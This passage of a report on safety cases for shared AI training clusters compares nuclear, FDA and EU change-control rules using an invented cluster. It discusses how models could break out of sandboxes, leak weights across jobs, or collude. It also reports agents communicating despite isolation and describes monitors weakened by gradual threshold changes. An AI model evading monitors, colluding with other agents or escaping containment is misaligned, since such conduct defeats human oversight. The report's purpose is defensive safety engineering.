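- The deployment context tolerates some errors. This depends on what people use the model for.

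Two runs that both use debate could therefore share only the argument about the method, and only if they use debate in the same way. A change to the judge or the debate rules might break the link between winning and honesty.

OpenAI's plans for outside assessment are similar. ITPro reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest RL run, while the research company Goodfire will study models during training runs. Their findings will apply directly to those models, and another team would need a reason to think they also apply to its own.

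The containment argument no longer applies once a model leaves the cluster. According to IT之家, OpenAI's employees can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, and the company relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring at that stage. A developer that had contained a model well but neglected the evidence about its alignment would have little to support a decision to deploy it internally.

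One cluster-wide argument can therefore cover network containment, most of weight security, the emergency stop and the shared monitoring infrastructure. For each run or model, the developer has to argue separately that the training rewards the right behaviour, that the monitor works on that model, and that the model's capabilities and alignment are acceptable. Small, routine jobs that use an already approved model may need almost no separate argument, while a frontier RL run needs a lot. This fits OpenAI's decision to ask for safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

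### How railways share an argument

Railway engineers have long had to combine shared safety arguments with local ones. A supplier may sell the same signalling computer to dozens of railways, and proving again at every station that the computer fails safely would be wasteful. The European standard EN 50129, which covers safety-related electronic systems for signalling, provides for three kinds of safety case.

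A generic product safety case covers a piece of equipment, such as the signalling computer, regardless of where it is installed. A generic application safety case covers a class of uses, such as controlling junctions under one country's operating rules. A specific application safety case covers one installation, such as the junction outside a named station, with its own track layout and wiring. It deals separately with the design for that site and what engineers built there.

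A list of what the standard calls safety-related application conditions links the levels. The product case might hold only if the power supply stays within a certain range and technicians test a component every year. A case that relies on the product must either show that it fulfils each condition or pass that condition on to whoever relies on the case. By the time the railway opens the junction, somebody should have taken responsibility for every condition.

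For an AI cluster, the generic product could be one version of the sandbox software, and the generic application could be RL training with code execution on clusters of a given design. The specific application would be one frontier run on one cluster. The team responsible for the run would cite the two generic cases and show that the run meets their conditions, so the run's own case would mostly contain the material in the last column of the table above.

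A smaller job, such as data processing, could enter the cluster without a specific case of its own if it met certain conditions, for instance by using an approved model. This is an envelope argument, and railways use the same kind for junctions. The safety case for a junction covers any train that meets conditions on things like weight and brakes, so it doesn't need to list every train.

The analogy is weakest for the models themselves, which lack the stable designs that safety cases in older industries depend on. Lee and colleagues explain that AI developers discover a model's capabilities only after training it, and that its behaviour can change with scale, prompting or fine-tuning. Unlike a version of the sandbox software, a model in the middle of RL training isn't a stable product in the railway sense, because every training step alters its weights. If a developer treated "our current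 frontier model" as a generic product, the safety case would be out of date a day later.

Lee and colleagues also propose reusable templates, which lay out the structure of a complete case, and patterns, which are smaller pieces of argument for recurring problems such as a model that keeps changing. These could save teams a lot of drafting. But two teams that fill in the same template share only the structure of an argument. Each still needs evidence for its own claims, whereas a railway that cites a product case relies on both the supplier's argument and the supplier's evidence.

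### Modules and contracts

Modular safety cases divide the argument by subject. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, set out the approach in 2001, when aircraft designers were moving functions that used to run on separate computers onto shared hardware. They wanted to upgrade one function without rewriting the argument for the whole aircraft. Each module contains the argument for its own claims and lists the claims it needs from elsewhere. A contract records which modules take part, which claim in one module meets a need in another, and that the modules' assumptions are consistent. If engineers change the inside of a module and it still meets its contracts, the arguments in the other modules still hold.

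The invented cluster might have these three modules:

| Module | What it guarantees | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | No job in an approved sandbox can reach the internet | Every model stays below the hacking limit; monitoring reports attacks on the perimeter early enough to stop them |
| Monitoring | Staff learn of serious misbehaviour within a stated time | Containment prevents jobs from altering the monitor; the monitor has passed tests on the current model |
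| Training run | The run's model stays below the hacking limit; its graders do not reward cheating | No job can reach the internet; staff learn of serious misbehaviour in time |

Setting out the dependencies like this makes circular arguments easier to see. Containment relies on monitoring to report attacks, while monitoring relies on containment to protect the monitor. Each argument looks reasonable if the other is true, but both would fail together if a model found a way to attack the perimeter and silence the monitor at the same time. The developer has to make at least one guarantee hold without the other, perhaps by running the monitor on separate machines that no job can contact.

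Contracts also depend on teams using terms in the same way. Lee and colleagues warn that teams may understand a "robustness claim" in substantially different ways. On a cluster, the containment team might define the hacking limit by how well a model attacks sandboxes, while a research team reports scores from a test of attacks on websites. The model would then appear to meet the limit even though nobody had measured its ability to attack sandboxes. The contract should therefore name the test, the tools available to the model and the highest permitted score.

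Shared aircraft computers, like clusters, rely on partitions to keep different functions apart. Contracts between avionics modules deal mostly with accidental faults, since software such as a fuel gauge controller doesn't try to escape its partition. A cluster's contracts have to hold even when a capable model is trying to defeat their guarantees.

### Where to draw the boundary

The developer has to draw a system's boundary before dividing the system into modules. Long pictures this boundary as a border on a large causal diagram. For a cluster, the diagram would have an arrow wherever one job, service or person can affect another. If the border surrounds only job A, job B is outside it but can still affect A through shared storage. A's safety then depends on B, even though A's team has no authority over B.

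As Long explains, safety engineers normally deal with what lies outside the border by claiming only that the system is safe under particular environmental conditions, known as the operational design domain. For a self-driving car, these might be motorways in dry weather. For a job on a shared cluster, they would include the behaviour of the other jobs, for example that none of them writes instructions into files that this job's model will read. A research team can't easily inspect hundreds of other teams' jobs to check this, but a cluster-wide envelope helps because the limits on each job become part of the known environment of all the others.

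In *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty* (2026), Petri Autio, a product leader, asks whether the "agent" in the Hugging Face incident was the model's weights, one running instance, the model with its context, memory and tools, or the cluster of instances communicating through shared infrastructure. The agent might also have included the files through which one generation of agents influenced the next, or even the organisation of people and models around them. He points out that what a developer needs to fix depends on the answer. The developer might retrain the model if the weights are at fault, but if the problem is communication between instances, closing the channel may matter more than retraining.

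The causal border that matters for evaluation and intervention depends on the safety claim. For some claims it is probably the border around the model, such as a claim about whether a checkpoint knows how to carry out a certain attack. For a claim about what can escape from the cluster, the border must include every job that can help another one escape. A single safety case may therefore need several borders, and it should state which one each claim uses.

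### Jobs that are safe alone but not together

The envelope rule establishes that S holds for each workload, but people responsible for a cluster need to know whether the whole set of workloads is safe. S(w) can be true for every w in a set W while S(W) is false. This can happen in several ways.

The simplest way a claim can hold for each job but fail for the cluster is that small amounts add up. Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and each job may send 2 gigabytes of logs out of the cluster every day. One job would need 500 days to leak the weights, which seems slow enough for somebody to notice. Five hundred jobs could do it in a day without any of them exceeding its limit. The developer can fix this by also limiting the total that leaves the cluster, but only if it recognizes that the claim has to be about the total.

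Jobs can also combine their permissions. Suppose one job may read confidential files and write to shared storage but can't send anything out of the cluster. Another may read the shared storage and publish reports outside the cluster but can't read confidential files. A reviewer who looked at either job alone would find no way for a secret to leave. Together, the jobs could leak one through the shared storage, which appears in both applications as an ordinary service.

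The Oxford and SaferAI researchers looked for failures of this sort. According to Help Net Security, they used three methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants that can find problems caused by interactions, even when every part works correctly. They applied these methods to a generic AI developer pieced together from the public disclosures of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A cluster operator could do the same with its real design and would learn more, because the public record leaves out most of the connections between services.

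Interactions between models can also undermine the capability limit. In Franklin and Rachman's *Q&A* (2026) with the philosopher Christian List, Franklin, who studies agent safety at Google DeepMind, remarks that several agents can combine into something more competent than any one of them. If so, 50 agents could each meet condition C₁ and still be better at breaking out as a group than the single model that tested the perimeter. The worst corner of the envelope then has to include the largest number of agents the cluster permits and the closest cooperation its services allow. Testers would need to attack in groups of that size and share what they find.

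A developer might hope to avoid this by keeping agents apart, but it then needs evidence that the isolation works. OpenAI permits only authorised communication between agents, yet Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in an internal test communicated despite the isolation between them. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to check for attempts by models to collaborate. These checks are useful, but they make the separation between jobs depend partly on monitoring, and a developer has to retest its claims about monitoring for each new model.

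Some researchers conclude that safety work should start from the larger system. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) takes a whole-system approach to assuring AI. Bariach's essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026, written with Harry Law) argues that building well-behaved AI one model at a time isn't enough, because safety will depend on the world that the models share. On a cluster, the developer controls much of that shared world, including storage, caches and other services, so it has more power to shape the models' environment than anyone has to shape the environment of agents on the open internet.

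The operator can give the riskiest run its own storage, cache and part of the network. Far fewer jobs can then affect that run, so the argument about interactions can be shorter. This isolation requires duplicate equipment and uses expensive chips less efficiently. It may be worthwhile for a few frontier runs, while hundreds of routine jobs with weaker models continue to share one envelope.

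## Which changes need a review of their own?

After managers approve a cluster's envelope, someone has to screen later changes, which means deciding quickly which ones need a full safety review. A change needs one if it is material, meaning that it could make a claim, an assumption or a piece of evidence in the safety case false. It is hard to recognise a material change before making it. Regulators of nuclear plants and medical devices have written down methods for this, but whether a change counts as routine or serious can depend on the method used.

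### The American nuclear rule

A US nuclear plant operates on the basis of a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and analyses the accidents it might have. Section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59) sets out when the operator may change what the report describes without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current online text of the rule, defines a change as any alteration, addition or removal that affects a design function, the way staff perform or control that function, or an analysis showing that the function will work. A design function is, roughly, a job that the safety report relies on some part of the plant to do.

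The NRC revised the rule in 1999. Travers (1999), in *Plans for Final Rule*, presented the revision as a way to clarify when an operator must evaluate a change and when it must also get the NRC's approval. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, then wrote a procedure for applying the rule. NEI (2000) divides the work into applicability, screening and evaluation, and the NRC accepted the association's methods.

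At the applicability step, the operator checks whether a more specific regulation governs the change. It also checks whether the change requires new technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If it does, the change needs a licence amendment, however safe it looks.

Screening comes next. If a change affects no design function, no method of controlling one and no supporting analysis, in NEI's view it cannot meet any of the criteria for prior approval, and a full evaluation would waste effort. Screeners also have to look for indirect effects, since a part not mentioned in the safety report can still interfere with one that is. Screening takes some skill, and NEI's *Initial 10 CFR 50.59 Screening Qualification Training* includes an online examination.

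If a change does not pass screening, the operator compares it with eight criteria. If it meets any of them, the operator must obtain a licence amendment before going ahead. The right-hand column gives invented counterparts for an AI cluster.

| The change would... | On a cluster, for example |
|---|---|
| Make a known type of accident more than minimally more frequent | Break-out attempts succeed more often |
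| Make important equipment more than minimally more likely to malfunction | The monitor crashes more often |
| Make the consequences of a known accident more than minimally worse | An escaped model would hold passwords to more systems |
| Make the consequences of a known malfunction more than minimally worse | More jobs keep running unwatched when the monitor crashes |
| Make a different type of accident possible | A job can leak weights through a new shared service |
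| Make a malfunction with a different result possible | A full disk silently discards transcripts, where it used to stop the job |
| Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material | A model exceeds the hacking score that the perimeter was built to withstand |
| Depart from the approved method of analysis | A team replaces real break-out attempts with a simulation |

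The regulation does not define "more than minimal" numerically, so applying the first four criteria requires judgement. The last criterion has two exceptions: an operator may change part of a method if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, and it may switch to another method that the NRC has approved for the purpose.

In a later disagreement about digital controls, NEI drafted guidance under which a malfunction could have a "different result" only if the existing safety analysis contained an evaluation to compare it with. The NRC rejected this. The lack of an earlier analysis doesn't show that the result is unchanged. A cluster's safety case will be missing many analyses, and if each missing analysis counted as "no difference", the least complete safety case would permit the most changes.

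When an operator decides that a change does not need a license amendment, it must record its reasons and keep the record. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of these changes and a summary of each evaluation. Changes that the operator screened out are not evaluated or reported in this way, so the NRC may not learn of a change that was screened out by mistake.

### The British licence condition

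The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) regulates Britain's nuclear sites. Licence Condition 22 requires each operator to control any modification or experiment that may affect safety, and to classify it by its safety significance. Operators write their own arrangements for doing this. *LC22*, ONR's guide for inspectors (reissued in April 2026), explains what those arrangements should contain.

The condition covers both modifications and experiments. Modifications include repairs, replacements, and changes to procedures, safety-related software and the safety case itself. An experiment is any non-routine test. An American operator can screen out a repair that affects no design function, whereas a British operator starts by assigning it a category.

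A change's category depends on what could happen if people planned or carried it out badly. The top category, 1 or A, is for changes that could substantially increase radiological risk if done badly, or that would significantly alter the principles of the safety argument. ONR usually has to approve these first. Category B changes could cause a significant but less serious increase in hazard, and the operator informs ONR of them. Category C changes could not significantly increase the risk even if done badly, and ONR doesn't normally consider them. Category D changes could not affect nuclear safety.

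ONR wants operators to grade the unmitigated consequence of a change, assuming that no safety system works. For example, an engineer replacing a valve that has an automatic backup should ask what would happen if the new valve failed and there were no backup. Some operators may take limited credit for an existing safety system, provided it has a proven record, the change clearly does not affect it, and it works without further action from anyone.

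This approach makes it harder to argue that a change is minor because its design is good, since design quality is one of the things a reviewer is supposed to check. It also makes the review depend heavily on the category, so ONR's *LC 22* (2022) lists ratifying the category as a separate step. Changes in higher categories get an independent review and may go to a nuclear safety committee. ONR notes that inadequate internal challenge has contributed to major accidents.

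Operators can divide a modification into stages. ONR may then set a hold point between two stages, which the operator can't pass without ONR's formal consent. Operators may be tempted to split one serious change into several that each look small. Inspectors are meant to look for this, and to check that somebody has assessed the combined effect, if necessary in a "master" proposal that covers every stage. Operators also keep a register of current and planned modifications, so that two teams don't make conflicting changes to the same equipment.

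Temporary changes need the same control as permanent ones, plus a time limit and a check that the plant has returned to its approved state. Inspectors also count modifications where the work is finished but nobody has formally closed the paperwork. A large number may be a sign of wider problems with training or management.

### Approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a problem closer to an AI developer's. A manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If the device contains an AI model, the manufacturer may want to retrain it every few months, and applying again each time would be slow.

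In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides such a plan into three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA wants a limited number, each of which the manufacturer can test.
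- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass mark before anyone has seen the results.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, how one change affects another, and the cumulative effect of making them all.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, by the law firm Ballard Spahr, describes the same arrangement in the version the FDA issued in August 2025. Plans are optional, according to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), and a manufacturer without one can keep submitting each significant change.

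A manufacturer that has a plan can document a change and go ahead if the plan lists the change, the manufacturer followed the protocol, and the device met the pass mark. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to assess the change under the ordinary rules, which will probably mean a new application.

The FDA applies both questions strictly in its hypothetical examples. In one, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a stated margin of the original version's. The manufacturer retrains the model and finds that it can now also predict instability before it begins. That might be an improvement, but the plan has no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer must apply again before marketing the new ability.

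In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the manufacturer cannot use the reference standard named in the protocol and substitutes a different one. This change also needs a new application, because the FDA would treat the substitution as a deviation, and a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal to sell.

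If a change fails its test, the manufacturer normally records the failure and does not make the change, although it may test again if it finds that the cause had nothing to do with the plan. Changing the plan usually requires a new application, so a manufacturer cannot lower the pass mark after a failed test.

### How the three compare

| | 10 CFR 50.59 | Licence Condition 22 | Change control plan |
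|---|---|---|---|
| Who classifies the change | The operator | The operator, with independent review for higher categories | The manufacturer, using a list the FDA has approved |
| What they compare it with | The safety report, including changes since its last update | The safety case, and the worst result of a botched change | The plan; tests use both the original device and the last version |
| Do cumulative effects count? | Partly: the baseline includes earlier changes, but there is no running total | Yes: inspectors look at combined effects and at splitting | Yes: the manufacturer assesses all the planned changes together |
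| When an outsider sees it | Beforehand if it meets a criterion; otherwise within 24 months, or not at all if screened out | Usually beforehand for category A; ONR is informed of B and normally not involved in C | Before any listed change, as part of the plan |

All three let the organisation that wants to make the change classify it first. The FDA gives that organisation the least discretion, because checking a change against a short list and a pass mark takes less judgement than deciding whether an increase in risk is minimal. The FDA's approach only works for changes that somebody could describe in advance.

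An AI cluster has no regulator equivalent to the NRC, ONR or FDA. Three senior managers at OpenAI can veto a training run, but they work for the company. A developer that borrowed one of these rules would have to decide who acts as the regulator, and the choice matters most for changes that look harmless to the team proposing them.

### Seven changes to an invented cluster

The invented cluster's safety case claims that no job can reach the public internet. It corresponds to the plant's safety report, and the people who approved it correspond to the regulator. The case has two fixed limits, which work like technical specifications: no job may have a route to the internet, and no model may score above 60 on a stated set of hacking tests. The perimeter has a proven record against models that score up to 60, and it does not depend on the monitor.

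For the British rule, a change belongs in category A if a botched version could let a model act outside the cluster, and in category B if it could cause serious harm only inside. For the FDA's method, suppose the approvers have accepted a plan that lists three kinds of change:

- Operating-system patches, if every isolation test passes on a few separate hosts first.
- Changes to the monitor's threshold, if the monitor still catches at least 87 per cent of the misbehaviour in a fixed test set. The original monitor caught 90 per cent.
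- More training data of a kind already in use, if the retrained model cheats no more often than the original in tests and stays within the hacking limit.

The engineers now propose seven changes:

1. A routine security patch fixes a flaw in the hosts' operating system.
2. A new training environment rewards a model for breaking into simulated web servers. Earlier environments taught mathematics and ordinary programming.
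3. A more capable checkpoint scores 72 on the hacking tests.
4. A looser network rule lets data-processing jobs contact a supplier's public website for one week.
5. A higher alert threshold halves the monitor's false alarms, but it now catches 88 per cent of the misbehaviour in the test set.
6. New training data adds 50,000 programming problems from a supplier the team already uses.
7. The cluster gets 2,000 more chips of the same type as its existing 10,000. The new hosts go into a room that also has sockets for the office network.

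| Change | 10 CFR 50.59 | Licence Condition 22 | Change control plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Screen out: it does not weaken isolation or alter how isolation works | B: a bad patch could break isolation between jobs, but the perimeter would remain | Go ahead if the isolation tests pass |
| Training environment | Prior approval: a model trained to attack servers makes a new type of accident possible | A: it could teach the model to defeat the perimeter | New approval: the plan does not list it |
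| Stronger checkpoint | Prior approval: it breaks a fixed limit | A: nobody has shown that the perimeter can hold this model | New approval: the plan does not list it |
| Network rule | Prior approval: it breaks a fixed limit | A: it opens the perimeter, if only for a week | New approval: the plan does not list it |
| Monitor threshold | Evaluate: no prior approval if the increase in missed misbehaviour is minimal | B: a badly set monitor could miss serious harm inside the cluster | Go ahead: 88 per cent is above the pass mark |
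| Training data | Evaluate: probably no prior approval if the usual inspection finds nothing new | B: bad data could teach the model to cheat or cause damage | Go ahead if the retrained model passes |
| More chips | Screen out: the same design does the same job | A: a host plugged into the wrong socket would bypass the perimeter | No approval needed: record the change as usual |

The classifications depend on these details. For instance, if the safety case had assumed a maximum number of cooperating agents because the cluster had only 10,000 chips, adding chips would affect an analysis, and the American operator could not screen the change out.

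### Where the rules disagree

The training environment, the checkpoint and the network rule need approval under all three methods. This is clear for the checkpoint and the network rule, since each contradicts something the safety case states outright. It is less certain for the training environment. If the safety case had described the permitted training tasks only as "programming", a screener could argue that it already covered breaking into simulated servers. Anyone who uses the American method on a cluster therefore needs a baseline specific enough for a screener to recognize a new kind of task.

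The chips produce the sharpest disagreement. An American screener considers what the proposed change would do, and the proposal is for more of the same equipment on the same internal network. Under the British condition, the operator also has to consider an installer who plugs a cable into the wrong socket. I think the British answer is more useful here, because a single miswired host could make the cluster's top-level claim false, and the remedy is cheap. Removing the office sockets from the room would probably bring the change down to category C. (Equipment of the "same type" deserves a second look as well, as the San Onofre plant in California found with its replacement steam generators.)

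The British method is less attractive for the security patch. Independent review takes time, and a model might find the flaw in the hosts before the patch goes in. ONR allows rapid review of urgent changes, but a cluster that patches its hosts every week would be better served by a tested routine that the approvers have accepted in advance. Placing a change in category B depends on taking credit for the perimeter. Without that credit, the patch, the threshold and the training data would all move up to category A, and the reviewers would have little time left for the checkpoint.

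The approaches differ mainly in the baseline they use to judge a change to the monitor's threshold. Suppose engineers raise the threshold five times, and each time the monitor catches two percentage points less of the misbehaviour in the test set, so the share it misses rises from 10 per cent to 20. Compared with the previous version, the first change increases the misses by 20 per cent and the fifth by only 11 per cent, although the total doubles. An operator using 10 CFR 50.59 compares each change with a safety report that already includes the earlier ones, and could find every step minimal. Under the invented plan, the second change fails because the monitor then catches 86 per cent, which is below a pass mark tied to the original monitor. A British inspector might also notice the pattern in the register, but only if they were looking for it.

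Both nuclear methods also handle the new training data poorly, because they require people to judge a change before they make it, and nobody can reliably predict what a model will learn from 50,000 new problems. The FDA's method suits AI better because it relies on testing the retrained model. But a model may do damage during reinforcement learning, before the developer has a finished checkpoint to test, whereas a retrained patient monitor does nothing to patients until the manufacturer installs it.

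The same data could also raise the model's hacking score from 58 to 63. A change that everyone had correctly classified as routine would then have produced a checkpoint above the fixed limit, partway through a run. British-style stages would help, because the developer would repeat the hacking tests at set points during training and continue only if the model was still within the limit.

A cluster operator can combine the methods. Any change that breaks a fixed limit would go to the approvers. Frequent, well-understood changes could follow a tested plan with pass marks tied to the original baseline. For everything else, a screener would write down which claims the change might affect, and who checks that answer would depend on the worst result a botched change could have. The patch and the threshold change would then go ahead on their test results, the training data change would go ahead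 in stages, and somebody would check the cables before the new chips are used.

Even the combined method starts with a person proposing a change. But some changes happen without a proposal. A model can become better at hacking halfway through a run, or a supplier can make an unannounced change to a service the cluster uses. A cluster therefore also needs triggers based on what its models can do, like the one that brought Astra's jobs under extra monitoring in August.

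## What do AI laws and company frameworks count as a change that needs a new assessment?

Nearly all the triggers for a new assessment in AI laws and company frameworks concern an individual model. They depend on how capable the model has become, how much computing power went into it, or whether its developer is about to release a new version. They cover the training cluster only indirectly, as part of the security around a model. The European Union's triggers are among the most detailed and come closest to covering a change such as a new network rule.

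### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, and places extra duties on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. Developers can meet the extra duties by signing a voluntary code of practice, which includes the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

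A developer that has signed the code must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The report explains why the model's risks are acceptable, much as a safety case would. The developer has to update it after finding reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The code gives five examples of such grounds:

- The model's abilities, tendencies or access have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use.
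- People use the model in materially different ways, or developers have built it into different products.
- The model, or a similar one, has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
- New evidence suggests that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate.
- A condition that the developer named in the report has come about. Every report has to list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

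If the developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the changed version. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" after it learns of the problem. It must also send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed.

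A model in training usually has no Model Report yet. The developer instead runs lighter tests at trigger points that it chooses and justifies. These points may depend on elapsed time, training compute, the stage of development or the tools the model can use. Such tests could have detected the rise in the invented model's hacking score from 58 to 63 partway through a run, if the trigger points had been close enough together.

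### Models judged similarly safe or safer

The code lets a developer do less work on a model that closely resembles a "safe reference model". The reference model must have passed a full assessment, with its report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

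For a given risk, the new model counts as similarly safe or safer if three conditions hold. First, the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen. Second, the model scores no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to that risk, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. Third, the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds for concern.

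This works somewhat like an envelope argument, with the reference model marking the limit. But the envelope for a cluster also limits the network, the sandbox and the number of cooperating agents, whereas the code mainly compares one model with another. Suppose two models both score 58 on the hacking tests, but the second trains on a cluster with a miswired host. The scores would not show this difference, which would matter only under the last condition, and only if somebody knew about the host.

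Small increases could also add up over a chain of comparisons, as in the example where engineers raised a monitor's threshold five times. The code offers some protection, since a newer model must complete a full assessment before it can serve as a reference. That seems to exclude a model that skipped parts of the assessment because it resembled an earlier one.

If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped. That delay may be manageable for a model on the market, but many training runs could start and finish on a cluster in that time.

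### When a modified model becomes a new one

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) explain when further training creates a new model and makes a new company responsible for it. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

In the EU, whether further training creates a new model depends on who does it. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that all later development by the original developer is part of the same model's lifecycle, however much compute it uses. An outside company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Freshfields, another law firm, describes this threshold as a stand-in for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic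 risk. If the outside company can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company that fine-tunes it with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP becomes the provider of a new model, because the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the original developer could use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for reinforcement learning, and it would still legally be the same model.

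A model that still counts as the same model after extra training can need a new assessment. The original developer would have to update its Model Report if the extra training undermined the justification. The one-third rule determines who is responsible. It would be a poor way to screen changes for safety, because a short fine-tuning run can teach a model to attack servers while using a tiny fraction of the original compute.

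A company that becomes a new provider by modifying a model normally has to document only its own modification. But if the model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

Some models on a research cluster may fall outside these rules. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by the European Commission, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. However, the Commission counts a model as on the market if its developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. An experimental checkpoint that nobody uses outside the cluster would probably be exempt, even though it could still try to break out.

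### State laws in America

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting any later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no numerical threshold for a substantial modification, but developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in a published framework how they decide whether a model has changed enough to require a new report.

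OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's requirement as well as the EU's. The framework lists triggers for updating reports on models covered by EU law, but it doesn't define "substantial modification" for California. OpenAI could reasonably apply similar triggers in California, although an outsider would have trouble showing that it had missed a trigger there.

SB 53 also requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must send summaries of their assessments of these risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A new route out of the cluster might therefore appear in a summary, but possibly long after the engineers opened it.

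New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow California's law closely, and its main trigger is also the release of a new or substantially modified model. How much Illinois' SB 315 adds for a cluster depends on whether its duties apply to the model or to the infrastructure, and whether they arise before release.

### Company frameworks

Most developers' own frameworks also tie assessment to the model. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that nine, including OpenAI's, set capability thresholds. Nine also specified when or how often the company would run tests, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment.

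OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework closely follows the EU code, but its wording is narrower in places. Under the code, a developer can skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access have not changed. OpenAI's exception applies if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed", and doesn't mention tendencies or access. A model that gained a new tool but performed the same on capability tests might need an update under the code but not under OpenAI's wording. However, OpenAI lists riskier uses and integrations as separate reasons to update a report, which may cover many of these cases.

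OpenAI may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk profile has materially changed. The second trigger is broad enough to include a change in the model's surroundings, such as a network engineer's work, but someone has to recognise that the work has changed the model's risk.

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework addresses a model's surroundings more directly. It calls for review if the deployment conditions of an existing frontier model change significantly, for example because customers can now fine-tune it, and the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. This resembles the test for a material change to a safety case, but OpenAI wrote it for a model in use, so it does not easily fit a research cluster with many unfinished models. The safety-case guidelines that OpenAI issued in September fit that setting better.

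Anthropic used to set fixed thresholds for reassessing its models. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment when a model reached four times the "effective compute" of the last model the company had fully assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. Effective compute combines the computing power used with gains from better algorithms.

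Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced these triggers with Risk Reports that Anthropic publishes every three to six months. If the company releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it also explains how the new model affects the analysis. The old triggers made it easier to tell when an assessment was overdue because they relied on two numbers. The new reports suit a cluster better because they can consider several models and their safeguards together, but a dangerous change made just after one report might not be assessed until the next, months later.

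Under the September 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind assesses a frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions that have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. METR explains that the framework's critical capability levels are the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in a particular way.

### Altman and Brockman's proposal

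On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide standards and limits on how far AI can surpass human abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the limits could change as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow.

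For the first threshold, OpenAI suggests asking whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. The Greek technology site Infocom links this choice to OpenAI's finding that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on how to measure progress and how monitoring must improve before they cross each threshold.

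OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens. If it gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a model would cross a threshold when its perplexity fell below an agreed figure.

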